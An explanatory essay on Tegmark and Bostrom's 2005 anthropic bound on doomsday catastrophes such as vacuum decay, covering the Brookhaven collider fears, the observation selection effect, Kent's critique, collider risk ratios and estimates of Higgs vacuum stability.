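# Tegmark and Bostrom's bound on doomsday catastrophes such as vacuum decay

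## Why can't we infer safety from the fact that Earth has survived?

On 8 December 2005 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published a short paper in *Nature* on how often natural events destroy habitable planets. They considered exogenous catastrophes, meaning disasters whose frequency does not depend on human activity, and specifically those that permanently sterilise a planet or a whole region of space. They argued that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that such disasters are very rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Using the date of Earth's formation instead, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that sterilising catastrophes strike a given place at most about once per billion years.

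The *Nature* version, "Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?", is a brief communication of less than a page, with the calculation in an online supplement. A longer version, "How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?", appeared on the preprint server arXiv the same day. Press accounts tended to report the result imprecisely. Ball (2005), in *Are you confident about that?*, reported that one habitable planet is sterilised every 1.1 billion years, and Kruglinski (2006), in *Doomsday Odds Calculated*, wrote of at most one habitable planet destroyed every billion years. The figure is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower, and it applies to each place separately. A galaxy with a million habitable planets could therefore lose one every thousand years without exceeding the limit.

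### The fears about Brookhaven's collider

The paper grew out of a scare about a particle accelerator. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island in New York, was completing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). It was built to smash gold nuclei together hard enough to melt their protons and neutrons into a plasma of quarks and gluons, the particles inside them. The collider ran for a quarter of a century and made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven's *A Smashing Success* (2026).

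Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, traces the alarm to an article in *Scientific American* in March 1999. One reader, Walter Wagner, wrote to ask whether the collider was certain to stay below the energy needed to make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the black hole scenario was not credible. He said the collisions might produce "strangelets", lumps of a new form of matter, but that a doomsday from them was not plausible either. In July the *Sunday Times* ran the story as "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". By then Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered a black hole, a strangelet and a change in the vacuum itself.

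In the black hole scenario, a collision squeezes matter so tightly that it collapses under its own gravity, and the resulting black hole swallows nearby matter until the planet is gone. The scales involved make this implausible at RHIC. By Kapusta's figures, a black hole with the energy of two colliding gold nuclei would have a radius of 10⁻³⁴ femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), while a gold nucleus has a radius of 7 femtometres.

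The strangelet scenario is more complicated. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists had suggested that matter with a roughly equal share of a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei, so that a small lump of it, called a strangelet, could grow by converting the matter it touched. Whether it grew would depend on its electric charge. A positive strangelet would repel other nuclei, gather a cloud of electrons and remain harmless. A negative one would attract a nucleus and absorb it, turn positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb the next. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) estimated that at about 0.3 billionths of a gram the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth, where it might go on to convert the whole planet into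 a ball about 100 metres in radius. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to matter, heavy-ion collisions could make them, and their preferred charge were negative. They thought each condition unlikely.

### How a vacuum can decay

The remaining scenario is vacuum decay. In quantum field theory, fields fill all of space, and a "vacuum" is a state in which they have settled down with no particles present. Jaffe and colleagues compare the possible states to the liquid and solid phases of water. One can also picture a landscape where height represents energy and a ridge separates two valleys. Fields at rest in the higher valley are stable against small disturbances, but a lower-energy state lies across the ridge. Physicists call the higher valley a metastable or "false" vacuum and the lowest one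 the true vacuum.

Quantum mechanics allows the fields to tunnel through the ridge, and Coleman (1977), in *Fate of the false vacuum*, worked out how. Coleman's comparison is with a superheated liquid, one that is hotter than its boiling point but has not yet boiled. Tiny bubbles of vapour keep forming in it. Most are too small to last, because the energy it takes to make a bubble's surface exceeds the energy gained from its interior, and they shrink away. Once in a while a bubble forms that is large enough to grow, and it then converts all the liquid it can reach. For a bubble of true vacuum of radius R with a thin wall, the energy is

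E(R) = 4πσR² − (4/3)πεR³,

where σ is the energy per unit area of the wall and ε is the difference in energy density between the two vacuums. The wall term dominates when R is small, and the volume term wins when R is large. Since tunnelling cannot create energy, the bubble appears at the radius where the two terms cancel, R₀ = 3σ/ε. From there it expands according to

R(t)² = R₀² + c²t²,

with c the speed of light and t the time since it formed. Coleman expected R₀ to be around a femtometre, give or take a few orders of magnitude, so ct overtakes R₀ almost at once and the wall then moves at very nearly the speed of light. Coleman and De Luccia (1980), in *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay*, extended the theory to include gravity and found that in some cases it makes decay from a vacuum like ours less likely, or even impossible. Where decay does occur, it changes the properties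 of the particles that make up all known matter. The wall would cross the Earth in about four hundredths of a second.

The universe could still be in the wrong vacuum after so long because a metastable vacuum can last much longer than the present age of the universe, as Turner and Wilczek (1982) explained in *Is our vacuum metastable?*. They added that which valley the fields ended up in depends on how the universe cooled after the Big Bang. Whether our vacuum is metastable remains unsettled. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their forces, implies that it is when extrapolated to energies far beyond any experiment, but many physicists doubt the extrapolation. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) approached 105 specialists and received 20 answers. The mean probability of metastability was 45.6%,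 but the answers split three ways: seven respondents gave between 70% and 95%, seven gave 10% or less, and six chose 50%, often to mean that nobody can know.

### The argument from cosmic rays

Coleman had left open whether a collision between two very energetic particles could set off a bubble. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered the question in *Nature* in 1983 without needing to know the height of the ridge. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with one another since long before accelerators existed. Hut and Rees estimated that about 10⁵ collisions at energies of 10¹¹ GeV or more have taken place in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which something travelling at the speed of light could have reached us by now. A bubble that started anywhere in that region would already have arrived. An energy of 10¹¹ GeV is about a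 hundred million times the 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) that laboratory machines barely exceeded when Hut looked back on the work in *Vacuum Stability*. In a 1984 follow-up, Hut extended the argument to heavy nuclei.

The Brookhaven report quantified this. If each collision of a certain kind has a probability p of triggering decay, the chance that N such collisions all fail to trigger it is about e^(−Np), which is tiny unless p is no larger than roughly 1/N. A machine that makes n collisions of the same kind therefore carries a risk of at most about n/N. Jaffe and colleagues put N at 10⁴⁷ for collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC-like energies and expected about 2×10¹¹ collisions over the machine's lifetime, which gives a bound of 2×10⁻³⁶. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer in cosmic rays than iron, so collisions between two of them are rarer by the square of that factor, and the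 bound rises to 2×10⁻²⁶. They remarked that the collider would be safe even if the estimate were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Physicists had reasoned this way before. In January 1978 a committee in Berkeley considered whether an earlier accelerator, the Bevalac, might create a self-growing form of dense nuclear matter. According to the document that Kapusta reprints, the committee dismissed the idea partly because cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without creating any. Jaffe and colleagues made a similar argument about strangelets, estimating that 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred on the Moon's surface at the energies of an older Brookhaven machine. Dar and colleagues call the comparison with natural collisions the "standard answer" to such worries about new accelerators.

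### What every survivor sees

Our existence shows that no bubble of vacuum decay has formed in our past light cone, and Tegmark and Bostrom did not dispute this. They objected to the standard answer's further inference that bubbles are therefore rare. Observers arise only in places that catastrophes have spared, so they will find no catastrophe in their past however dangerous the universe is. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

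Tegmark and Bostrom consider an extreme case in which intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years, about the age of the Earth, to arise on a planet. In that case, the fact that Earth has lasted this long gives no ground for rejecting, at 99% confidence, the hypothesis that a typical region is sterilised every 1,000 years. The arXiv text uses 10,000 years, but the argument is the same with either figure.

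The catastrophe timescale, τ, is the average waiting time for a sterilising catastrophe at a given place. If catastrophes strike at random at a steady rate, the chance that a planet survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). In a simple example, two universes each have a billion habitable planets, far apart from one another, and observers appear on every planet that lasts 4.6 Gyr.

| | Quiet universe | Violent universe |
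|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe timescale τ | 46 Gyr | 0.46 Gyr |
| Chance that a planet lasts 4.6 Gyr | about 90% | about 0.0045% |
| Planets with observers | about 905 million | about 45,000 |
| Sterilising catastrophes in those planets' past | none | none |

An astronomer on one of these planets wants to know which universe the planet is in. Its history contains no sterilising catastrophe, but every astronomer in either universe would report the same. This evidence has probability 1 under either hypothesis, so it favours neither. If someone had instead picked a planet at the start and waited to see whether it survived, its survival would favour the quiet universe by about 20,000 to 1. People who infer safety from Earth's survival treat Earth as if it had been picked this way, but it came to our attention only because people live on it.

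The example depends on both universes being large enough to contain survivors. If a universe had only a handful of planets, the violent hypothesis would probably leave no observers, so the existence of any would count against it. In Tegmark and Bostrom's 1,000-year case, the chance of lasting 4.6 Gyr is about 1 in 10 to the power of two million, while the visible universe holds some 10²¹ stars by Dar and colleagues' estimate. Survivors could be expected only if space extends vastly farther than we can see, as it would if it were infinite. Whether having 20,000 times as many inhabited planets should also count somewhat in favor of the quiet universe is central to the later dispute over the "anthropic shadow", the past catastrophes that we could not find in our own history because they would have prevented our existence.

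The selection effect only rules out Earth's survival as evidence of safety, and the limit that Tegmark and Bostrom put in its place draws on astronomical estimates of when planets form. Ball's suspicion that they were conjuring knowledge out of ignorance therefore does not fit this part of the paper. Critics had made the same complaint about the "doomsday argument", which predicts how long humanity will last solely from the assumption that we do not live at a special time.

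### Why vacuum decay is the hardest case

For most cosmic dangers, we can get around the selection effect by looking at what has happened elsewhere. Astronomers can count supernovae and gamma-ray bursts in other galaxies, and they can see impact craters on uninhabited worlds. Even strangelets would leave traces. Life on Earth could have survived the Moon's conversion to strange matter, provided the conversion did not spread, so the fact that the Moon is still ordinary matter is some evidence about the risk. A star converted by a strangelet would probably explode much like a supernova, as Dar and colleagues argued, and astronomers know roughly how often stars explode.

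Observers outside a vacuum decay bubble cannot see it coming, because its wall travels at practically the speed of light and arrives together with the first light that could have revealed it. Coleman wrote that there would be "essentially no warning of its approach until its arrival". The Andromeda galaxy, for example, is about 2.5 million light years away. If a bubble had destroyed it two million years ago, telescopes would still show an ordinary spiral galaxy for another half a million years, until the wall reached us. The fact that every galaxy in the sky looks intact is therefore no reassurance, since any bubble near enough and old enough for us to see would already have destroyed us.

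The cosmic-ray argument for the vacuum's safety is therefore the most vulnerable to this objection, since all 10⁴⁷ of its harmless collisions lie inside a light cone that had to be free of bubbles for anyone to exist to count them. Some specialists still rely on survival as evidence. Eleven of the 20 physicists who answered Stone and colleagues said there was zero chance that any technology, however advanced, could reliably induce decay in a metastable vacuum, and four of them reasoned that if decay could be induced, it would have happened already.

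The comparison between nature and the laboratory still holds. If heavy-ion collisions can trigger decay at all, cosmic rays must do so far more often than any collider, whether or not anyone is left to notice. A limit on the natural rate would therefore also limit the risk from accelerators, as long as it was based on a fact about Earth that survivors would be more or less likely to observe depending on how often such catastrophes occur. Tegmark and Bostrom chose how late Earth formed in the history of the universe.

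## How does Earth's formation date limit the rate of catastrophes?

If sterilising catastrophes were common, few places would stay intact for long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Earth formed about 9.1 Gyr after the Big Bang, when the universe was two-thirds of its present age. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) calculated how short the catastrophe timescale τ would have to be for Earth's late formation to be very surprising.

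### Deriving the limit

The calculation starts from a formation history for habitable planets, f_p(t_p), which gives the relative number that form at each time t_p after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom took it from a model of the Milky Way in *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life* (Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson, 2004). The model multiplies the rate of star formation by the probability that a star has a suitable amount of heavy elements and the probability that life around it escapes supernovae. Rocky planets cannot form with too few heavy elements, while with too many, giant planets tend to form and migrate towards the star, destroying any Earth-sized planets on the way.

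The next step is to multiply the formation history by e^(−t_p/τ), the probability that a place stays intact from the Big Bang until t_p. Rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 then gives the distribution of formation times that observers should find:

f_p*(t_p) ∝ f_p(t_p) e^(−t_p/τ).

Observers take time to evolve, however, and nobody knows how long they usually need. Let t_o be the delay between a planet's formation and the moment when someone on it works out its age. On Earth t_o was 4.6 Gyr, but elsewhere it could follow any distribution f_o(t_o). The place must now survive for t_p + t_o, and the calculation has to add up all the possible delays:

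f_p*(t_p) ∝ ∫ f_o(t_o) f_p(t_p) e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) dt_o = f_p(t_p) e^(−t_p/τ) × ∫ f_o(t_o) e^(−t_o/τ) dt_o.

The integral on the right does not contain t_p, so it reduces the number of observers on early and late planets by the same factor. This factor cancels when the distribution is rescaled, so the unknown delay does not affect the distribution.

This argument works only if the delay between a planet's formation and the appearance of observers does not depend on when the planet formed. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) makes this assumption explicit. Suppose that early planets rarely produced observers for an unrelated reason, such as heavier radiation in young galaxies. Observers would then find late formation dates even if catastrophes were frequent. The effect would have to be large to matter, though. At τ = 1.1 Gyr, a place is about 40 times as likely to be intact 5 Gyr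 after the Big Bang as at 9.1 Gyr, so planets from the earlier date would have to be roughly 40 times less likely to produce observers.

An example with invented numbers shows how the survival factor works. Suppose that 35% of habitable planets form at 5 Gyr, 40% at 7 Gyr and 25% at 9.1 Gyr. The table gives the share of observers who live on planets that formed at each date.

| Formation time | No catastrophes | τ = 2 Gyr | τ = 1 Gyr |
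|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Gyr | 35% | 66% | 86% |
| 7 Gyr | 40% | 28% | 13% |
| 9.1 Gyr | 25% | 6% | 1% |

If catastrophes were rare, an observer on one of the last planets to form would not find its formation date surprising. With a catastrophe timescale of τ = 1 Gyr, only one observer in a hundred would live on a planet that formed so late.

With the Milky Way's formation history in place of these invented numbers, the probability of a date of 9.1 Gyr or later falls to 5% at τ = 2.5 Gyr, 1% at 1.6 Gyr and 0.1% at 1.1 Gyr. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore ruled out timescales shorter than these at 95%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. The 95% confidence level means that if τ were shorter than 2.5 Gyr, a date as late as Earth's would have a probability below 5%. It does not mean that τ has a 95% probability of being longer than 2.5 Gyr, which would also depend on how plausible each value of τ was beforehand.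 Thomas also counts Earth's survival as evidence and obtains a limit of 4.5 Gyr at 95% confidence.

### Kent's objection

The factor e^(−t_p/τ) covers the 9.1 Gyr before Earth existed. It assumes that a catastrophe in that period would have prevented Earth from forming or from ever supporting life. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (16 December 2005), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected that most of the disasters under discussion would not have had this effect. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed, and a supernova cannot sterilise one before life begins. He also pointed out that a black hole or strangelet that arrived before the solar system formed would probably not have stayed nearby.

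For disasters that strike only existing planets, the place has to survive for t_o rather than t_p + t_o. The distribution becomes

f_p*(t_p) ∝ f_p(t_p) × ∫ f_o(t_o) e^(−t_o/τ) dt_o ∝ f_p(t_p),

and τ disappears altogether. Planets of every date lose the same fraction of their potential observers. In the toy case, the shares would stay at 35%, 40% and 25% whether catastrophes struck every billion years or every thousand. Earth's formation date would then reveal nothing about their frequency.

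Kent's objection is right about these disasters but does not apply to vacuum decay. The years before Earth formed count for vacuum decay, because a bubble that swept through this region 6 Gyr after the Big Bang would have destroyed the gas that later became the Sun and Earth.

Two days later Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, withdrew the objection and some criticisms of the paper's accelerator estimate. He promised a revised version "in due course", but none had appeared on arXiv by April 2025. On the day Kent withdrew the objection, Tegmark and Bostrom posted a revision of their own paper, in which they thank Kent and use the formation date only to limit vacuum decay. The version already printed in *Nature* applies the limit to exogenous catastrophes in general.

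### Planets and stars that are still there

For black holes and strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom's revision relies on objects whose destruction would not have prevented our existence. The nearest are the other planets of the solar system. A planet that had collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter would keep its mass, so astronomers would detect its pull on its neighbours but not see it. All seven planets are intact after 4.6 Gyr. If each faced the same independent risk, the chance of this would be e^(−7×4.6/τ), which is below 0.1% for any τ shorter than about 4.7 Gyr. This limit is stronger than the one from Earth's formation date and does not depend on a model of the Galaxy.

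However, the fates of neighbouring planets might not be independent. If a collapsing planet threw out black holes or strangelets that then destroyed Earth, we could only find ourselves in a solar system where no planet had collapsed, and the selection effect would return. The revision therefore uses planets around other stars, in particular those that pass in front of their star and block some of its light. Such a planet must still be roughly its normal size, because a collapsed one would be far too small to cause the dimming. These planets are also too far away for their collapse to have destroyed Earth.

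This evidence has grown since 2005. The Kepler space telescope, which looked for this kind of dimming, helped raise the number of known planets into the thousands. Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, mention a star about 11.2 Gyr old, more than twice the age of the Sun, that has Earth-like companions.

The abundance of stars more than 10 Gyr old is further evidence that stray black holes and strangelets rarely destroy planets, because stars' stronger gravity makes them more likely than planets to capture them. A chain reaction that spread from star to star more slowly than light would also leave dark gaps that we could see before it reached us. Vacuum decay is the only scenario that none of these checks covers, so it is the only one that still requires the argument from Earth's formation date.

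### Newer histories of planet formation

Tegmark and Bostrom estimated that the assumptions behind the formation history could shift their results by 20%. They allowed for variations of about 10% in the catastrophe rate over time. They also allowed for similar differences in the density of matter between regions a billion light years across, which would affect how often cosmic rays collide. They concluded that a better calculation might change the limits by "a factor of order unity", or a small multiple at most.

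The choice of formation history matters because Lineweaver and colleagues published two versions. One includes the time that complex life needs to evolve, which they put at 4 ± 1 Gyr, and in that version 75% of suitable stars are older than the Sun. The other leaves evolution out, and only about 30% are older. Tegmark and Bostrom's method requires the second version because the method already accounts for evolution separately, through t_o. Earth did not form late by that measure, but the argument only requires that it formed later than observers would expect if catastrophes were frequent.

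The limit is not very sensitive to this difference. If the latest group in the toy case made up 70% of planets instead of 25%, with 15% in each of the other two, the timescale excluded at 99.9% confidence would fall only from about 0.63 Gyr to 0.49 Gyr. The chance of survival falls exponentially with time, so the limit depends more on how long before Earth the first sizeable group of habitable planets appeared.

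Later work agrees that many formed long before Earth:

- Lineweaver (2001), in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, had already estimated that 74 ± 9% of Earth-like planets are older than ours.
- Behroozi and Peeples put the figure at 80%, both in the Milky Way and in the universe as a whole.
- Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2016), in *Terrestrial planets across space and time*, found that rocky planets in the local universe are 7 to 8 Gyr old on average, and cited Tegmark and Bostrom's argument as one use for such figures.
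- *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) has about 77% of the stars that might harbour complex life older than the Sun.
- Madau (2023), in *Beyond the Drake Equation*, found that the solar system is younger than the typical temperate rocky planet in our part of the Galaxy.

Behroozi and Peeples qualify the claim that Earth formed "late", because planets are still forming. If the gas around galaxies keeps turning into stars, Earth will have formed before at least 92% of all the Earth-like planets that will ever exist. Strictly, Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation should include these future planets, since some may have observers, but they hardly matter when τ is short. Most will form 100 Gyr or more from now, and at τ = 1 Gyr almost no region would last that long.

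The most recent of these histories allows a rough check on the limit. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, found that planet formation peaked about 4 Gyr after the Big Bang. By their estimate, the density of Earth-like planets had reached a tenth of its present value by about 3.3 Gyr. Combine that early tenth with the 20% of planets that, according to Behroozi and Peeples, formed no earlier than Earth. The late planets' share of observers is then at most

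(0.20 × e^(−9.1/τ)) / (0.10 × e^(−3.3/τ)) = 2e^(−5.8/τ),

which falls to 0.1% at τ ≈ 0.76 Gyr. This understates the limit, because it ignores every planet that formed between 3.3 and 9.1 Gyr and treats all the later ones as if they were as old as Earth.

Lapi and colleagues also say that gamma-ray bursts, supernovae and outbursts from galactic centres made many early planets uninhabitable. If these events removed four-fifths of the early group, the figure would still be about 0.63 Gyr. So a limit of roughly a billion years does not depend on Tegmark and Bostrom's particular model.

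### Why the danger from bubbles grows

The assumption of a steady catastrophe rate is harder to defend. Our past light cone grows as the universe ages, so even if bubbles form at a constant rate in each cubic light year, the number that could have reached a given place rises faster and faster.

The physicist Don Page gives the general rule. In *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* (2006), the probability that a place has survived is

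P = e^(−AV),

where A is the number of bubbles that form per unit of volume per unit of time, and V is the four-dimensional volume of the past light cone, which counts both the space it covers and how long it covers it. The distance from which a bubble could have arrived grows in proportion to time, so the volume of space within reach grows as its cube, and the duration adds a fourth power. V is therefore proportional to t⁴ in a universe that does not expand. The same is true of one whose expansion is governed by matter, as ours was for most of its history.

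In their revision, Tegmark and Bostrom credit the astrophysicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé with this point. They replace the survival probability e^(−t/τ) with e^(−(t/τ)⁴), where τ is a characteristic time rather than the average wait at a constant rate. The new formula gives late-forming planets much less weight, which raises the lower limit on τ. In the toy case, where observers take 4.6 Gyr to evolve on every planet, the timescale excluded at 99.9% confidence rises from about 0.63 Gyr to about 8 Gyr.

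But the unknown delay no longer cancels, because e^(−((t_p + t_o)/τ)⁴) does not split into one factor for t_p and another for t_o. If observers in the toy case took 1 Gyr to evolve, about 5% of them would live on the latest planets at τ = 8 Gyr, instead of 0.1%. One solution is to compare Earth only with planets where observers took as long to evolve as we did. The distribution of delays then cancels again, provided it does not depend on formation date.

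The higher limit on τ does not make the future safer, because the danger is greater now than it was on average in the past. At τ = 8 Gyr under the new law, a bubble has about a 94% chance of arriving in the next billion years, compared with about 80% at the toy case's constant-rate limit of 0.63 Gyr.

Page also argued that if decay were very rapid, it would be surprising that we evolved so late, and suggested using star formation times to make the estimate more precise. At the highest rate of bubble formation that Page allowed, described as "rather conservative", the universe would have an even chance of lasting another 86 million years.

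### What the limit allows

Tegmark and Bostrom's limit does not support their conclusion that life on Earth is "highly unlikely" to be annihilated by an exogenous catastrophe in the next billion years. At τ = 1.1 Gyr and a constant rate, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 1 − e^(−1/1.1), or about 60%. Even at τ = 2.5 Gyr, which they could exclude only at 95% confidence, the chance is 33%. To bring it below 1%, τ would have to be at least 100 Gyr. Vacuum decay may well be that rare, but we cannot establish this from Earth's formation date.

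Tegmark and Bostrom's claim that the risk is tiny on human timescales is better supported. At τ = 1.1 Gyr, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.09% in a million years and one in 11 million in a century. Even at Page's highest rate, the chance is only about one in a million per century.

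## What does the bound imply for particle accelerators, and what does physics say directly?

Tegmark and Bostrom extended their limit to particle colliders, on the condition that equivalent collisions happen more often in nature than in the machines. They took from the Brookhaven report that natural events would set off any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator. If the natural rate is below 10⁻⁹ a year, the accelerator's risk is then below

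10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹² a year,

or one in a trillion, which they described as "reassuringly small".

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent disputed both the factor of 1,000 and the claim that the resulting bound is reassuring. Kent argued that the factor is only 10 on the Brookhaven study's most conservative assumptions, so the risk could be as high as 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Those assumptions are unlikely, but anyone who sets them aside has to show that their probability is small compared with 10⁻¹². Kent also thought it highly contentious to call a risk of 10⁻¹² a year reassuring when the loss would include everyone alive and all future generations. Kent soon withdrew some of the remarks on accelerators, but both points are worth checking.

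### How often the same collisions happen in nature

Jaffe and colleagues do not state either ratio, and their figures imply very different ones for vacuum decay and for strangelets.

For vacuum decay, the relevant natural collisions far outnumber those in a collider. By their estimates, about 10³⁷ collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold have occurred in our past light cone. Averaged over the age of the universe, that is roughly 7×10²⁶ a year, compared with 2×10¹⁰ a year at RHIC. The ratio is more than 10¹⁶, so a natural rate of vacuum decay below 10⁻⁹ a year would put the collider's risk below 10⁻²⁵ a year. Tegmark and Bostrom's figure is therefore 13 orders of magnitude higher than it needs to be for vacuum decay.

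Strangelets are harder to compare. When a cosmic ray strikes a nucleus on the Moon, any strangelet it makes flies on into the soil and will probably break up before it stops, but a head-on collision at RHIC could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that strangelets were a million times less likely to survive on the Moon than at the collider. They considered four kinds of lunar collision that might count as equivalent to RHIC's. The annual ratios in the last column come from dividing their totals by the Moon's 5 billion years and RHIC's planned ten.

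| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent | Limit on the risk over RHIC's planned life | Surviving strangelets per year, Moon compared with RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at an older machine's energies | 2×10⁻¹¹ | 100 times as many |
| Gold on iron, at an older machine's energies | 2×10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times fewer |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ | 5,000 times fewer |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energies | 1 (no limit) | 500 million times fewer |

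In three of the four cases, the collider would produce dangerous strangelets more often than cosmic rays do on the Moon, so Tegmark and Bostrom's condition fails. The Moon still provides a limit in two of those three, because cosmic rays have been hitting it for so long. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, added that the Moon provides no limit if we count only gold-gold collisions, which match the experiment most closely.

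Stars give a better limit because astronomers can watch so many of them. The supernova argument of Dar and colleagues limits the risk to 2×10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten years, or 2×10⁻⁹ a year. It does not cover strangelets that last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but less than the millions of years a star takes to form. These could destroy the Earth without ever having destroyed a star.

Jaffe and colleagues therefore relied mainly on theory. One model, which they considered very generous to strangelet production, gives a probability of 2×10⁻³⁵ that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet. This estimate may well be a better guide than the lunar data, but it comes from theory rather than observation. The figure of 10⁻¹² a year does not follow from the observations for strangelets.

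### Is one in a trillion small?

With 6 billion people alive, a risk of 10⁻¹² a year amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year, or one death for every 170 years of operation. A risk of 10⁻¹⁰ a year would amount to 0.6 expected deaths a year, or 15 over RHIC's quarter of a century. These are upper limits, since the true risk may be zero.

The calculation leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, roughly estimated their number. If 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each, and humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth has left, there are 10¹⁷ lives to come. A risk of 10⁻¹² a year then means an expected loss of 100,000 lives a year. A count of expected deaths also leaves out other species and the record of human culture, and gives no extra weight to losing everyone at once.

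Kent based an acceptable level of risk on British rules for nuclear waste, which call for further reductions until the risk of serious harm is below 10⁻⁶ a year, in accidents that would typically kill about five people. Applying the same standard to the whole population requires a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations lowers this to 10⁻²². A risk of one in a trillion exceeds both limits, the first by a factor of 1,000, while the 10⁻²⁵ for vacuum decay is below both.

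Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova argument, rejected this arithmetic, calling it "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population. Others at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and at Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid. Kent puts the asteroid risk at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year, so 10⁻¹² would pass easily. He replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one, and that asteroid impacts may be avoidable anyway. The stronger defence is that physics experiments have benefits. Kent accepted that these might outweigh a small risk, but a laboratory that argued this way would have to say that the risk was worth taking, and could no longer call it negligible.

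### The chance that the argument is wrong

All of these figures assume that the reasoning behind them is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when a probability is very small. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is 10⁻¹² a year, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk in that case is one in a million a year. The total is

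10⁻¹² × 0.999 + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁹,

which is 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. For 10⁻¹² to be even roughly right, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻⁹ a year.

A one in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

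The Brookhaven case is one of their examples. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect, and their correction depends on anthropic reasoning and a complicated model of planet formation. Kent's objection to the first version supports the point, since it forced Tegmark and Bostrom to narrow that version's scope within days.

The weak part of the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has a good value for it. A mistake in a calculation about the Moon does not make strangelets more likely to exist. Someone who finds the theoretical case against strangelets convincing could set this term far below one in a million, but would have to defend that number separately.

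Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. Their model for this is a 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator. Giddings and Mangano argue that any black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't they would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. The paper gives no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. By the formula above, we can learn almost nothing about the total risk from a number that small, because the total depends on how likely the other arguments are to hold if one fails.

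### How long the vacuum should last

For vacuum decay, physicists can also calculate the natural rate directly from the properties of known particles. The calculation concerns the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. When the field is very strong, its energy density is approximately

V ≈ λH⁴/4,

where H is the strength of the field and λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. The value of λ changes with energy. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, pushes it down as the energy rises, and with the measured masses it becomes negative. The energy then falls below that of our vacuum, which means that a lower valley exists on the far side of the ridge.

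Steingasser (2024), in *Higgs criticality in and beyond the Standard Model*, gives the rate at which bubbles form in a given volume as proportional to

e^(−8π²/(3|λ|)),

with λ taken near its lowest point, at around 10¹⁷ GeV. Because λ is small and sits in the denominator of an exponent, tiny changes have huge effects. At λ = −0.01 this factor is about 10⁻¹¹⁴³, and making λ 10% more negative increases it by a factor of 10¹⁰⁴.

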